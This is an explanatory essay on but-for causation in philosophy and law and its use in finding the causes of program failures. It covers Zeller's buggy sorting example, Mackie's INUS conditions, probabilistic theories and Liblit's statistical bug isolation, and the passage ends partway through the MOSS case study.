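# But-for causation and how to find what caused a program to fail

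## What it means to say that a defect caused a failure

One event is a but-for cause of a later event if the later event would not have happened without it. Courts use but-for causation to decide whether a defendant's act brought about a harm. Philosophers have built theories of causation on it, and programmers rely on it, usually without using the name, when they change a line of code to see whether a crash goes away. It is also called *sine qua non* (Latin for "without which not") and counterfactual causation, the latter because it involves a claim about what would have happened if, contrary to fact, the cause had been absent.

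*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) defines a cause as an event that precedes another event, the effect, and "without which the event in question would not have occurred". A defect is wrong code that can lead to a failure when it runs, and a failure is wrong behaviour that someone can see from outside the program. So a defect caused a failure if the failure would not have occurred without the defect. A programmer can repeat a run as often as she likes with one thing changed. Zeller contrasts this with history, where nobody can rerun the 2000 US presidential election without the "butterfly" ballot of West Palm Beach to settle whether that ballot made George W. Bush president.

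The wording comes from the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the main explicit test for "cause in fact" in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) is whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for what the defendant did. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 ruling on discrimination at work, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A programmer could follow the same instruction to find what caused a failure.

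Philosophers took up the but-for test later than lawyers did. Beebee (2022), in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*, finds that legal textbooks routinely used it through the first half of the twentieth century, when most philosophers either ignored causation or explained it by laws and regularities. Hume had offered versions of both the regularity account and the counterfactual account in 1748. The American philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 paper did most to change philosophers' approach, first proposed a counterfactual definition in an undergraduate term paper in 1958, when he was about seventeen. Beebee thinks he probably did not know of the lawyers' test at the time.

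### From defect to failure

Zeller divides the process that leads from a wrong line of code to a wrong output into four steps. A programmer creates a defect. An input leads the computer to execute it. The executed defect produces an infection, which is a wrong part of the program's state, such as a variable with the wrong value. The infection spreads through later states until it shows as a failure. Elsewhere, "bug" can mean the defect, the infection or the failure, and "fault" means the defect for some writers and the infection for others.

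Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, illustrate the process with `sample`, a 43-line C program that sorts the numbers a user types after its name. Typing `sample 9 8 7` correctly gives 7 8 9, but typing `sample 11 14` gives 0 11. The 14 is missing, and the output includes a 0 that the user didn't type.

The defect is in line 35. In C, `argc` counts the words on the command line, including the program's own name, so it is one more than the count of numbers to sort. The program correctly makes an array (a row of memory cells) of length `argc - 1` and copies the numbers into it. Line 35 then calls the sorting routine with `shell_sort(a, argc)`, where the second argument sets how many cells to sort and should be `argc - 1`. The routine therefore sorts one cell too many, and the extra cell holds whatever is in memory just after the array.

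| | `sample 9 8 7` | `sample 11 14` |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `argc` | 4 | 3 |
| Numbers in the array | 9, 8, 7 | 11, 14 |
| Content of the next cell | 1961 | 0 |
| Cells after sorting | 7, 8, 9, 1961 | 0, 11, 14 |
| Output | 7 8 9 | 0 11 |

In the failing run, the computer executes the call on line 35. The routine's variable `size` becomes 3 when it should be 2, which is the first infection. Because the stray 0 is the smallest of the three values, it moves to the front and pushes the 14 out of the array, which infects the array as well. The program then prints the first two cells.

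In the textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller makes two separate changes to confirm that the defect caused this failure. First, he halts the failing run at the start of the sorting routine, changes `size` from 3 to 2 and resumes the run. In a separate test, he corrects the call to pass `argc - 1` and recompiles the program. Both times the output is 11 14. The infection and the defect are therefore both but-for causes of the failure, at different points in the same causal chain.

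### Where the chain breaks off

Zeller holds that every failure can be traced back to an infection, every infection to a defect, and every defect's execution to an input. But a defect may not lead to a failure, because the chain can stop at any point. In the simplest case, the computer never executes the defect. Every successful sort in `sample` executes the defect, because line 35 lies on the only path to the output, but large programs contain a lot of code that a given input never reaches.

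A defect can also run without infecting anything. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a short program that should return the median of three numbers x, y and z. In one branch it returns y where it should return x. With the input 2, 1, 3, it returns 1 instead of 2. The input 3, 3, 5 runs the same faulty line, but x and y are both 3, so the line produces the right value.

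An infection can also disappear before anyone sees it, as in `sample 9 8 7`. That run executes the same defective call as the failing one, and its state becomes infected in the same way, since `size` is 4 when it should be 3. The output is right only because the memory cell after the array holds 1961. This value is larger than 9, 8 and 7, so it stays at the end, where the program does not print it. If the cell had held 5, the program would have printed 5 7 8.

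Abou Assi and colleagues use the established name "coincidental correctness" for passing runs of this sort. They call it weak if the defect only runs and strong if the defect also infects the state. They say infections get lost wherever a computation maps many values to few. For example, a program that keeps only the remainder of x after division by 3 gets 1 whether x has the correct value 1 or the infected value 4.

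Such luck is common. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) planted 122 changes meant as defects, one at a time, in OpenStack, a system for running cloud computing services, and put each altered version through the same series of operations. Of the 116 changes that ran, 65 led to an observable failure and 51 did not. Some of those 51 may have been harmless rewrites rather than cases of luck, because the researchers did not check whether each change altered what the code does. The older study by Abou Assi and colleagues avoids this weakness because it used 395 real defects that developers had found and fixed in Java programs. The researchers placed a check after each defect to record whether it had run and whether the program's state had gone wrong. They counted about 38 times as many strongly coincidental passes as failing tests, and about 60 times as many weakly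 coincidental ones.

The fact that a defect ran is weak evidence that it caused a failure, because a failing run can execute several defects, only one of which had anything to do with the failure.

### What "would not have occurred" means

The definition depends on a statement about a run that did not happen, so we need to know what makes such a statement true. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, answers with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. (Lewis believed that they really exist; most philosophers who use them do not.) The more a world resembles ours, the closer it is to ours. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. If A is impossible, the statement also counts as true.

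Let A be "line 35 passes `argc - 1`" and C be "the program prints 11 14". In a world where line 35 is correct and everything else is the same, including how computers work, the program prints 11 14. For it to print 0 11 with line 35 correct, something else would have to differ too, such as a second defect in the printing code or a fault in the processor. The world where only line 35 differs is closer to the actual one, so the statement "if A were true, C would be true" is true. Lewis gives no formula for closeness. Similarity in particular facts has to be weighed against similarity in laws of nature, and he accepts that the resulting vagueness carries over to causation.

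He uses such statements to define causal dependence. An event *e* depends causally on a distinct event *c* if two conditions hold: *e* would occur if *c* did, and *e* would not occur if *c* did not. When both events happened, the first condition is true because the closest world to ours is our own. That leaves the but-for test, which is that *e* would not have occurred if *c* had not.

The events must be distinct because an event can depend on one of its parts without being caused by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example that you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" was part of writing "Larry", not a cause of it. Similarly, `sample` could not have printed "0 11" without printing "0", but citing the "0" as the cause of the "0 11" explains nothing. Lewis takes causal dependence to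 be enough for causation but not required for it, because a backup cause might have produced the effect anyway, a situation known as preemption.

According to Lewis, when we imagine an effect away, the closest world is one where history runs exactly as it did until just before the effect, and then some small thing goes differently. The cause still occurs but fails to produce its effect. In his example, if a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. Likewise, if `sample` had printed 11 14, the sorting routine would still have received the wrong size. The size therefore does not depend on the output, which would make the effect a cause of its own cause.

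Programmers need this rule because many symptoms appear before the failure does. When the sorting routine in `sample` shifts the 14 out of the array, it writes to memory that the program never reserved. That write comes before any output, and a tool that watches for memory errors could well report it first. But if the write alone were removed and `size` stayed at 3, the 0 would still move to the front and the program would still print 0 11. The stray write and the wrong output have a common cause, and neither caused the other. A programmer would wrongly blame the write by reasoning that without it `size` must have been right, and so the output would have been right too. Zeller's definition requires a cause to come before its effect, but this doesn't rule out the stray write, which does come before the output. Lewis makes the same point against philosophers who hoped to solve the problem with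 a rule about time order.

### One run or many

"The defect caused the failure" can be a claim about a single run, such as the one that printed 0 11 from the input 11 14. Philosophers call this token causation. "Passing `argc` to the sort causes wrong output" is about a kind of event, so it is a claim about type causation. Beebee illustrates the difference with "the short circuit caused the fire" and "short circuits cause fires."

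Lewis's analysis covers only token claims, and he points out that general claims are ambiguous. "Events of kind C cause events of kind E" may mean that some C has caused some E, that every E has some C among its causes, or that every C causes some E. For `sample`, the first reading is true, because the faulty call caused a wrong output in the run with 11 and 14. The second would be true only if the program had no other way to go wrong. The third is false, because the run with 9, 8 and 7 executes the faulty call and still produces the right output. A programmer who has seen only the passing run may conclude that the call is harmless, and a colleague who has seen the failing run may conclude that it is harmful, without the two disagreeing about any particular run.

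The two sorts of claim also need different evidence. Settling the token claim requires the failing run and a version of that same run without the defect. A thousand other runs can show how often the faulty call and wrong output occur together, but not whether the defect caused this failure. The correction to line 35 is relevant to both claims because it changes one run when a programmer tests it and every later run once she keeps it.

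### Electricity is a cause too

Zeller himself points out an awkward consequence of the definition, which is that a program's entire code is a cause of its failure, because without the code there would have been nothing to run. For the output 0 11, the but-for causes include the call in line 35, the user's choice of numbers, the 0 that lay after the array in memory, the power supply and the purchase of the computer. They even include the absence of a check in C on whether a program stays inside its arrays, since such a check would have stopped the run before it printed anything.

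Lewis accepts this, because he set out to say what it is to be one of the causes. He thinks people single out "the" cause by picking what is abnormal, under human control, good or bad, or merely what they want to talk about. He calls this "invidious discrimination" and leaves it out of his theory. Courts have to be more selective, because they must decide who is liable. The U.S. Supreme Court grants that the but-for standard can be sweeping and that events often have several but-for causes, and tort and criminal law also require "proximate cause", which excludes connections that are too remote or too freakish.

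Programmers, like courts, need to narrow down the but-for causes. A program would not have failed if the power had been off, but knowing that doesn't help anyone fix it. Zeller proposes looking for a minimal difference, one from which nothing can be dropped, between the failing case and the closest case that does not fail. This excludes the power as a cause, because a world without electricity is far from the closest such case.

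## How the but-for definition differs from regularity and probability accounts

Programmers look for causes by changing something and running the program again, but also by searching the records of past runs for events that tend to come before a failure. The second method fits the regularity account, which defines a cause as something its effect always follows, and the probability account, which defines a cause as something that makes its effect more likely. For many failures, the same events count as causes under these definitions and the but-for definition. When the definitions disagree, a programmer who relies on the wrong one may spend days investigating an event that had nothing to do with the failure.

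### Hume's two definitions

Hume (1748), in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, gives the regularity definition and the but-for definition in consecutive sentences. He first defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first "are followed by objects similar to the second". He then adds, "Or in other words", as if repeating himself, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

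The regularity definition covers every case of a kind and requires the cause to be enough for the effect. The but-for definition can apply to a single case and requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause. In the sorting program `sample`, the faulty call on line 35 runs whenever the program sorts, but the output is often right. So the call is not a cause of wrong output by the regularity definition, though it is a but-for cause of the output 0 11. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on counterfactual theories, it is hard to understand how Hume could have confused the two definitions, and he never developed the but-for version.

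Hume preferred regularities because nobody can observe a link between cause and effect. When one billiard ball hits another, an observer sees the first ball arrive and the second one move, but nothing that ties the two events together. Events seem to Hume "conjoined, but never connected". People call one event the cause of the other only after seeing many similar collisions, and he thinks their sense of a necessary link is just their habit of expecting the second event. People can observe regularities, at least in part, but the but-for definition depends on what would have happened in a run that never took place, which nobody can observe.

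### From regular succession to INUS conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes the simplest regularity theory, in which one event causes another if the two are next to each other in space and time, the first comes before the second, and an event of the second kind follows every event of the first kind.

The regularity account has trouble defining which runs are of the same kind. Runs "like this one" could be all runs of `sample`, all runs with two numbers, or all runs with 11, 14 and a 0 in the next memory cell, and the regularity holds for only some of these groups. The account also has trouble with causes that act only once. A meteor may have wiped out the dinosaurs, but there is no pattern of meteors wiping out dinosaurs, because dinosaurs can die out only once. Finally, some regularities are not causal. For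 example, the cock crows before every sunrise but does not cause it.

In 1843, John Stuart Mill revised the theory by defining the cause as the whole set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, including the absence of anything that would have prevented it. He also required the regularity to be a law of nature. On this view, a law is a regularity that belongs to the system of general truths that best balances simplicity against how much it covers. The regularity between the cock's crow and sunrise is not part of that system. One objection is that the right balance depends partly on what people want from a system, so facts about the world alone don't determine which regularities are causal.

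The best-known later version is by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. The short circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a group of conditions that was itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, after the initials of these four adjectives.

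The same analysis works for a crash. Suppose a program crashes in exactly two kinds of situation. It may leak memory (hold on to memory it no longer needs) during a long job, with no automatic restart to free the memory. Or it may open a corrupt file without checking it first. The full regularity is then:

crash ↔ (leak *and* long job *and* no restart) *or* (corrupt file *and* no check)

The double arrow means that each side holds whenever the other does. The leak is an INUS condition of the crash for these reasons:

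- **Insufficient:** a leak alone does not crash the program, because a short job ends before the memory runs out.
- **Necessary part:** a long job without a restart does not crash the program unless there is also a leak.
- **Unnecessary:** the program can crash without this group of conditions, because a corrupt file can also crash it.
- **Sufficient:** the program crashes whenever the leak, the long job and the missing restart come together.

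Mackie later prefers "nonredundant" to "necessary" for the N in INUS, because something else might have been able to replace that part of the group. He writes the regularity as (A and X) or Y, where A is the candidate cause, X is the rest of its group and Y covers all the other sufficient groups. Someone who says that A caused the effect on a particular occasion is often claiming that A is at least an INUS condition, that A and X were both present, and that every group in Y without A was incomplete. "At least" allows for simpler cases in which X or Y is empty.

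This brings the regularity account close to the but-for definition. If all the conditions in the leak's group were present and no corrupt file arrived, the program would not have crashed without the leak. Mackie's rough summary of his account is that the cause was necessary and sufficient "in the circumstances", which covers both of Hume's sentences.

Mackie's account can also set aside the power supply, which is a but-for cause of every failure. He says we always look for a cause within a "causal field", the range of cases we are comparing. If the field is all runs of this program on a working computer, the power is on in every run, so it cannot distinguish the runs that crash. If we ask why this computer stopped while the one next to it did not, the field is different, and the power could be the answer.

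A programmer can say that the leak caused the crash without knowing everything in X or any of the alternatives in Y. Mackie calls such partial knowledge of the formula "gappy" and thinks most of what people know about causes is like this.

### Causes that make their effects more likely

Many causes do not always produce their effects. Smoking causes lung cancer, though plenty of smokers never get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) surveys theories on which a cause only has to make its effect more likely. In symbols, C is a cause of E if

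P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

P(E | C) is the probability of E given that C happened. One estimate of it is the share of past runs with C that also had E.

This definition rules out some irrelevant regularities. Hexed salt always dissolves in water, but so does other salt, so the hex doesn't change the probability that it dissolves. Likewise, if a program prints its version number whenever it starts, that line comes before every crash but also before every successful finish, so printing it doesn't change the probability of a crash.

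But if leaks make crashes more likely, then a run that crashed is also more likely to have had a leak, so the formula doesn't identify which event is the cause. It also fails when two events share a common cause. A fall in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and also brings a storm, so a storm is more likely when the barometer falls, even though the falling barometer doesn't cause it. The air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two events go together although neither causes the other.

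Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed a solution in a book that came out in 1956, after his death. He says that C "screens off" A from E if

P(E | A and C) = P(E | C).

Once we know that the pressure has fallen, learning the barometer reading doesn't change the chance of a storm, so the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. On his definition, C is a cause of E if it comes before E, makes E more likely, and no event earlier than C or simultaneous with it screens it off from E. The definition excludes events later than C because intermediate steps can also screen off a cause from its effect. Once we know that a program has run out of memory, learning that a leak used it up may not change the chance of a crash, but the leak is still a cause. The American philosopher Patrick Suppes independently arrived at an equivalent definition in 1970.

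The following table applies the simplest version of each account to three invented failures. For the probability account, it uses only the first formula and leaves out the screening-off condition.

| Candidate cause and effect | Regularity | Probability | But-for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning line that comes before every crash | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| A timing defect that crashes 2% of runs | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
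| A retry that leads to a double charge, though retries make failed payments rarer | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |

### A warning line before every crash

Suppose a programmer has records of 1,000 runs of a program. In 50 of them, the program leaked memory until almost none was left, wrote "low memory" to its log and crashed a few seconds later. The other 950 runs had no leak, warning or crash.

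The warning passes the simple regularity test, because a crash followed every warning. It also passes the probability test, because 100% of runs with the warning crashed and 0% of runs without it did. But if the programmer deletes the statement that writes the warning and repeats all 1,000 runs, the same 50 crash, so the warning is not a but-for cause. The leak causes both the warning and the crash.

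Mackie's more elaborate regularities have the same problem. In an example from Bertrand Russell, factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock and workers in London then go home. Mackie conceded in his 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe* that the hooters met his conditions for a cause. The warning line meets them in the same way. Together with a long job, no restart and nothing else that could have triggered the warning, it is always enough for a crash, and the other conditions are not enough without it.

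Mackie concluded that a cause must also have "causal priority" over its effect. As a first approximation, this means that someone could in principle have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. Preventing the Manchester hooters would not keep the Londoners at work, and suppressing the warning would not stop the program from failing. This condition is very close to the but-for test. Mackie's final version instead requires that the cause was already settled at some time when the effect was still open, but he did not think this version succeeded.

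Later regularity theorists found a better answer, which needs more varied records. Suppose that the program also writes the warning when it tests itself, and that corrupt files can crash it too. The next 1,000 runs go as follows:

| What happened | Runs | Warning | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Leak during a self-test | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Self-test only | 20 | Yes | No |
| Corrupt file | 10 | No | Yes |
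| None of these | 920 | No | No |

"A leak or a corrupt file" covers all 60 crashes and no other runs. Blaming the warning instead of the leak requires excluding self-tests, because 20 of them produced a warning and no crash. But "a warning without a self-test, or a corrupt file" covers only 55 crashes, because the other five happened during self-tests. A complete formula for the crashes must therefore include the leak and can omit the warning. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed removing redundant conditions in this way in 2001, and Michael Baumgartner later built a full theory on the idea.

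The method gives the right answer here without anyone changing the program. It would have given no answer from the first 1,000 runs alone, because the leak and the warning always occurred together in them. It also has a theoretical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on regularity theories, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther showed in 2024 that Baumgartner's theory and their own can either do without causal notions or apply to the standard test cases, but not both.

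Andreas and Günther have also developed an inferential theory, on which we must be able to infer the effect from the cause, moving forward in time and using only basic laws. The rule that thunder follows lightning is not basic, because we can derive it from the physics of electrical discharges. In a program, the code could serve as the basic laws. One piece of code leads from low memory to the warning, and another leads from low memory to the crash. The rule that crashes follow warnings is derived from these, so it does not make the warning a cause. The entry concludes that counterfactual theories no longer have an obvious advantage over regularity and inferential ones. For debugging, though, the inferential theory is most useful to someone who already understands the code, and a programmer looking for a defect often doesn't.

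In the first 1,000 runs, the leak and the warning screen each other off, because every run with a leak crashed and so did every run with a warning. A defender of the probability account who replies that the leak screens off the warning is therefore relying on timing. Reichenbach's definition rules out the warning rather than the leak only because the leak came first.

Time order can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a certain input always triggers the leak. Among runs with that input, the chance of a crash is the same whether or not we also condition on the leak, so the earlier input screens off the leak. By Reichenbach's definition, the leak is then not a cause of the crash, even though fixing it would prevent the crash. This is a serious drawback for programs, because their earlier states usually determine their later ones.

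The programmer needs a run with a leak and no warning. The records contain none, but she can create some by deleting the statement that writes the warning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the word "do" to distinguish bringing something about from observing it. In the first 1,000 runs, P(crash | no warning) is 0, but P(crash | do(no warning)) is 5%, because 50 of the 1,000 runs still crash when she suppresses the warning. If she forces the program to write the warning in every run, 5% of the runs also crash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probabilistic causation, causal models that represent such interventions have largely replaced the older theories of probability raising.

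### A timing defect that crashes one run in fifty

Suppose a program has two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Because of a defect, one thread sometimes deletes a record while the other is still reading it, and the program crashes. This happens in 20 of 1,000 runs with the same input. After the programmer makes the threads wait for each other, none of the next 1,000 runs crashes.

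A simple regularity account does not identify the defect as a cause, because the defective code also ran 980 times without crashing. A probability account does, because the defect raises the share of runs that crash from 0% to 2%. The defect is also a but-for cause of each of the 20 crashes. In any of those runs, if the threads had waited for each other, the program would not have deleted the record too early and crashed.

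Mackie's account can also handle this case. The defect is an INUS condition, and X is the unlucky order in which the two threads reached the record. We can say that the defect was part of a sufficient condition without knowing that order. However, the account assumes that some set of conditions determines whether the program crashes. This is reasonable for most timing defects, because the operating system schedules the threads. If the crash depended on an event that nothing determines in advance, such as a radioactive decay, there would be no sufficient condition that included the defect. Lewis extended the but-for definition to such events by asking how likely the effect would have been without the cause.

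Probabilities also help answer practical questions that the but-for definition does not. They show how often the defect does harm, which matters when the programmer must choose between repairs. They also show that one successful run after a change is weak evidence that the change worked, since 98% of runs succeeded before it.

### A retry that prevents many failures and causes one

The third case reverses the probabilities. A shop's program asks a bank to charge a customer's card. If no reply arrives in time, the program sends the request again. A payment counts as failed unless the bank charges the customer exactly once. Without retries, 10% of payments fail, mostly because requests get lost, compared with 2% with retries.

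A program sent a payment request to a bank, and the bank charged the card, but its reply got lost. The program sent the request again, and the bank charged the card a second time. Without the retry there would have been only one charge, so the retry is a but-for cause of the double charge. Yet retries do not regularly lead to failures, since most are harmless, and they make failures less likely.

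Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* describes a golfer who slices her shot, so that the ball flies well to the right, bounces off a tree and drops into the hole. The slice caused this hole-in-one even though it made a hole-in-one less likely. Hitchcock argues that a claim about causes always compares the cause with some alternative. The slice lowered the chance of a hole-in-one compared with hitting the ball squarely, but raised it compared with not swinging at all.

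His reply works if we compare the retry with asking the bank whether it has already charged the card, because a blind retry is more likely to end in failure than asking first. It doesn't help if we compare the retry with giving up after the first request, because giving up makes failures more common overall. In this particular payment, though, giving up would have left the customer with a single correct charge.

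A better defence of the probability account is to consider only the circumstances that actually held. When the bank has already charged the card and its reply is lost, a retry that reaches the bank raises the chance of failure from 0% to 100%. When the first request is lost, a retry lowers that chance. The philosopher Ellery Eells would call retries a "mixed" cause of failure, because they raise its probability in some circumstances and lower it in others. One can also describe the effect more narrowly and say that retries make double charges more common, even though they make failed payments rarer. Both answers are sound, but the more details of a single payment the programmer includes, the fewer past payments she has to estimate the probability from. Eventually she is asking what would have happened in this payment without the retry, which is the but-for question.

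An event can also raise the probability of a failure without causing it. In another of Hitchcock's examples, two gunmen shoot at a vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits and the second misses. The second shot raised the chance that the vase would break from 50% to 75%, but it did not break the vase. Similarly, if two threads each have a 50% chance of damaging a record and only the first does, the second also raises the probability of damage. The second thread is not a but-for cause, because the record would have been damaged without it.

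Overall rates can mislead even about what retries do in general. Suppose the shop uses retries mainly for customers with poor connections:

| | Poor connection | Good connection | All payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without retries | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) |
| Failures with retries | 342 of 9,000 (3.8%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 344 of 10,000 (3.4%) |

Retries cut the failure rate to a fifth for both groups of customers, yet payments with retries failed more often overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison of totals goes the opposite way from the comparison within every group. With equal numbers of poor and good connections, the failure rates would be those given earlier, 10% without retries and 2% with them.

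Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms pointed out this problem for probability theories around 1980. Cartwright required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every set of background circumstances, while Skyrms required it only to raise the probability in at least one and lower it in none. Describing those circumstances requires holding fixed the other causes of the effect, except any that the candidate cause itself brings about. So the programmer must already know something about causes before she can use probabilities to find more. She could avoid much of this by switching retries on at random, which would tend to spread poor connections evenly over the two groups, but she would then be intervening in the program instead of just reading its records.

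### Mill's method of difference

Regularity theorists can make use of interventions too. Mill's method of difference compares a case in which the effect occurs with a case in which it does not, where the two are alike in every respect but one. Mackie shows why such a comparison is evidence for an INUS condition. Take a run that crashed and a run that did not, and suppose that they differ only in whether there was a leak:

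1. The second run did not crash, so no sufficient group of conditions was complete in it.
2. The runs differ only in the leak, so any group that does not include the leak was incomplete in the first run as well.
3. The first run did crash, so some sufficient group was complete in it.
4. That group must include the leak, which is therefore at least an INUS condition of the crash.

The argument assumes that some set of conditions is necessary and sufficient for the crash, and that the programmer has not overlooked a relevant difference. It does not show that the conditions common to both runs are irrelevant. If the runs differ in several ways, it shows only that a cause is somewhere among the differences. Mackie gives the example of someone who learns first that wine makes people drunk, and later that the alcohol in the wine does.

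He also considers what happens when someone has overlooked a difference. A programmer who compares a crashed run with a successful one may notice the warning line but miss the leak, and she would then conclude that the warning is an INUS condition. Two more runs would remove her reason for thinking so. In the first, she suppresses the warning but leaves the leak, and the program still crashes. In the second, she forces the program to write the warning when there is no leak and memory is plentiful, and it does not crash.

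For a regularity theorist, running the program again without the candidate cause tests a regularity. But-for claims also depend on regularities for evidence. When the programmer removes the leak and the new run succeeds, she still hasn't observed what the original run would have done without the leak. To infer that from the new run, she has to assume that runs alike in all relevant respects end alike. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie thought that nobody can observe whether a counterfactual claim is true, and that observed regularities are what entitle us to make one.

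Regularity and probability accounts have an advantage when nobody can repeat the failing run, for example because it depended on a customer's private data or on a machine that no longer exists. Records of other runs can still show which events made failures more likely, and statistical debugging uses these records to choose which events to investigate. The records don't establish whether a particular event caused the failure that nobody can repeat.

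INUS conditions have a further advantage over the simple but-for test. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, points out that removing a condition from a sufficient group is different from supposing that it was false. If we remove "there was a leak" from the list of conditions for the crash, we ask whether the remaining conditions still guarantee a crash, without assuming anything about whether there was a leak. In the but-for test, we imagine the whole situation without the leak, including any backup cause that would then have crashed the program. A sufficient group does not have to include the backup, so Strevens argues that Mackie's account can still count the leak as a cause in cases of preemption, where the but-for test fails.

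## Picking suspects from records of past runs

A programmer could look for the but-for causes of a failure by removing one candidate at a time and rerunning the program, but a large program has far too many candidates. In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), Liblit, Naik and colleagues tracked 857,384 yes-or-no facts about the runs of Rhythmbox, a music player with about 56,000 lines of code. At one run per second, testing each fact separately would take about ten days, and someone would first have to work out how to change each fact without changing anything else. It takes much less work to search the records of past runs for events that correlate with failures. A cause usually makes its effect more likely, so the programmer can limit her experiments to those events.

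### What the program records

Liblit and colleagues call each of these facts a predicate. It is a statement about one point in the program, such as "`x` is greater than `y` here", that is true or false whenever the program gets there. Their tool for C programs adds checks for three kinds of predicate:

- **Branches:** whether the condition of an `if` or a loop was true or false.
- **Returns:** whether a function returned a negative number, zero or a positive number. C functions often signal success or failure in this way.
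- **Scalar pairs:** whether a variable that has just received a new value is smaller than, equal to or larger than another variable or a constant. Many defects involve such boundaries.

Making every check would slow the program too much for ordinary users, so the tool makes the program choose at random when to carry out a check, at a rate of about once per 100 times it reaches one. For code that rarely runs, the researchers raised this rate, in some cases to 100%. When the run ends, the program sends back a report on whether the run succeeded and which predicates were true in at least one check. Each report misses most of what happened, but thousands of reports together show which predicates correlate with failures.

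Simple elimination is sometimes enough. In the lecture slides *Statistical Debugging*, Liblit gives an example with 1,710 predicates, three for each of 570 function calls. Of these, 1,569 were never true in any run, and another 139 were true in at least one successful run, which left two suspects. But if a failure depends partly on chance, the right predicate can be true in a run that happens to succeed, and one such run is enough to eliminate it. And when a program has several defects, its failures may not all share a predicate.

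### How much a predicate raises the risk of failure

Liblit and colleagues therefore score each predicate by how much it raises the chance of failure. The following fragment, which expands one of theirs, looks up a record and crashes if there isn't one:

```
1  f = find(name);
2  if (f == NULL) {
3      x = 0;
4      if (verbose)
5          print("no record");
6      y = *f;
7  }
```

`NULL` means that `f` points to nothing. Line 6 tries to read what `f` points to, which crashes the program. Suppose a programmer has records of 100 runs and, to keep the numbers simple, that the program made every check it reached:

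| Runs | `f == NULL` | `verbose` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | True | True | Crash on line 6 |
| 6 | True | False | Crash on line 6 |
| 5 | False | Not reached | Crash elsewhere, from another defect |
| 85 | False | Not reached | Success |

Let F(P) and S(P) be the numbers of failing and successful runs in which a check found the predicate P true. Then

Failure(P) = F(P) / (F(P) + S(P)).

`f == NULL` was true in ten runs, which all crashed, so its Failure is 1. But `x == 0` on line 3 also has a Failure of 1, because the program reaches line 3 only when it is about to crash. To correct for this, Liblit and colleagues calculate Context(P), which is the share of failures among all runs that checked P, whether they found it true or false. The score is the difference between the two:

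Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P).

| Predicate | Failure | Context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f == NULL` on line 2 | 10/10 = 1 | 15/100 = 0.15 | 0.85 |
| `x == 0` on line 3 | 10/10 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 | 0 |
| `verbose` on line 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 | 0 |

Only the condition on line 2 has a positive score. It is also a more useful clue than the crash location, which the programmer usually knows already.

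If Increase is above zero, P was true in a larger share of the failing runs that checked it than of the successful runs that checked it. This is probability raising, applied separately at each point in the program. To guard against chance, the researchers keep a predicate only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase lies entirely above zero.

### Nine defects in one program

To test the method on several defects at once, Liblit and colleagues put nine known defects into MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in software. Six had already been found and repaired. The other three were variations on these, with similar behaviour but different causes. Eight could crash the program, and one only made its output wrong. The researchers ran MOSS on about 32,000 random inputs and compared its output with that of a correct version. Of these runs, 5,598 failed. They also recorded which defects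 occurred in each run so they could check the results afterwards.

Of 202,998 predicates, 2,740 passed the test for Increase, which was still too many to read through. Ranking them by F(P) favoured predicates that were true in most runs, including successful ones. Ranking them by Increase favoured predicates that covered only a special case of one defect. The researchers therefore combined the two in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both parts are high:

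Importance(P) = 2 / (1/Increase(P) + log(NumF)/log(F(P))),

where NumF is the total number of failing runs. The table shows the top predicate under each ranking, with the Importance that this formula gives it.

| Ranking | Top predicate | Failing runs | Successful runs | Increase | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By F(P) | `files[filesindex].language != 15` | 5,045 | 22,554 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
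| By Increase | `((*(fi + i)))->this.last_token < filesbase` | 23 | 0 | 0.935 | 0.52 |
| By Importance | `files[filesindex].language > 16` | 1,585 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.84 |

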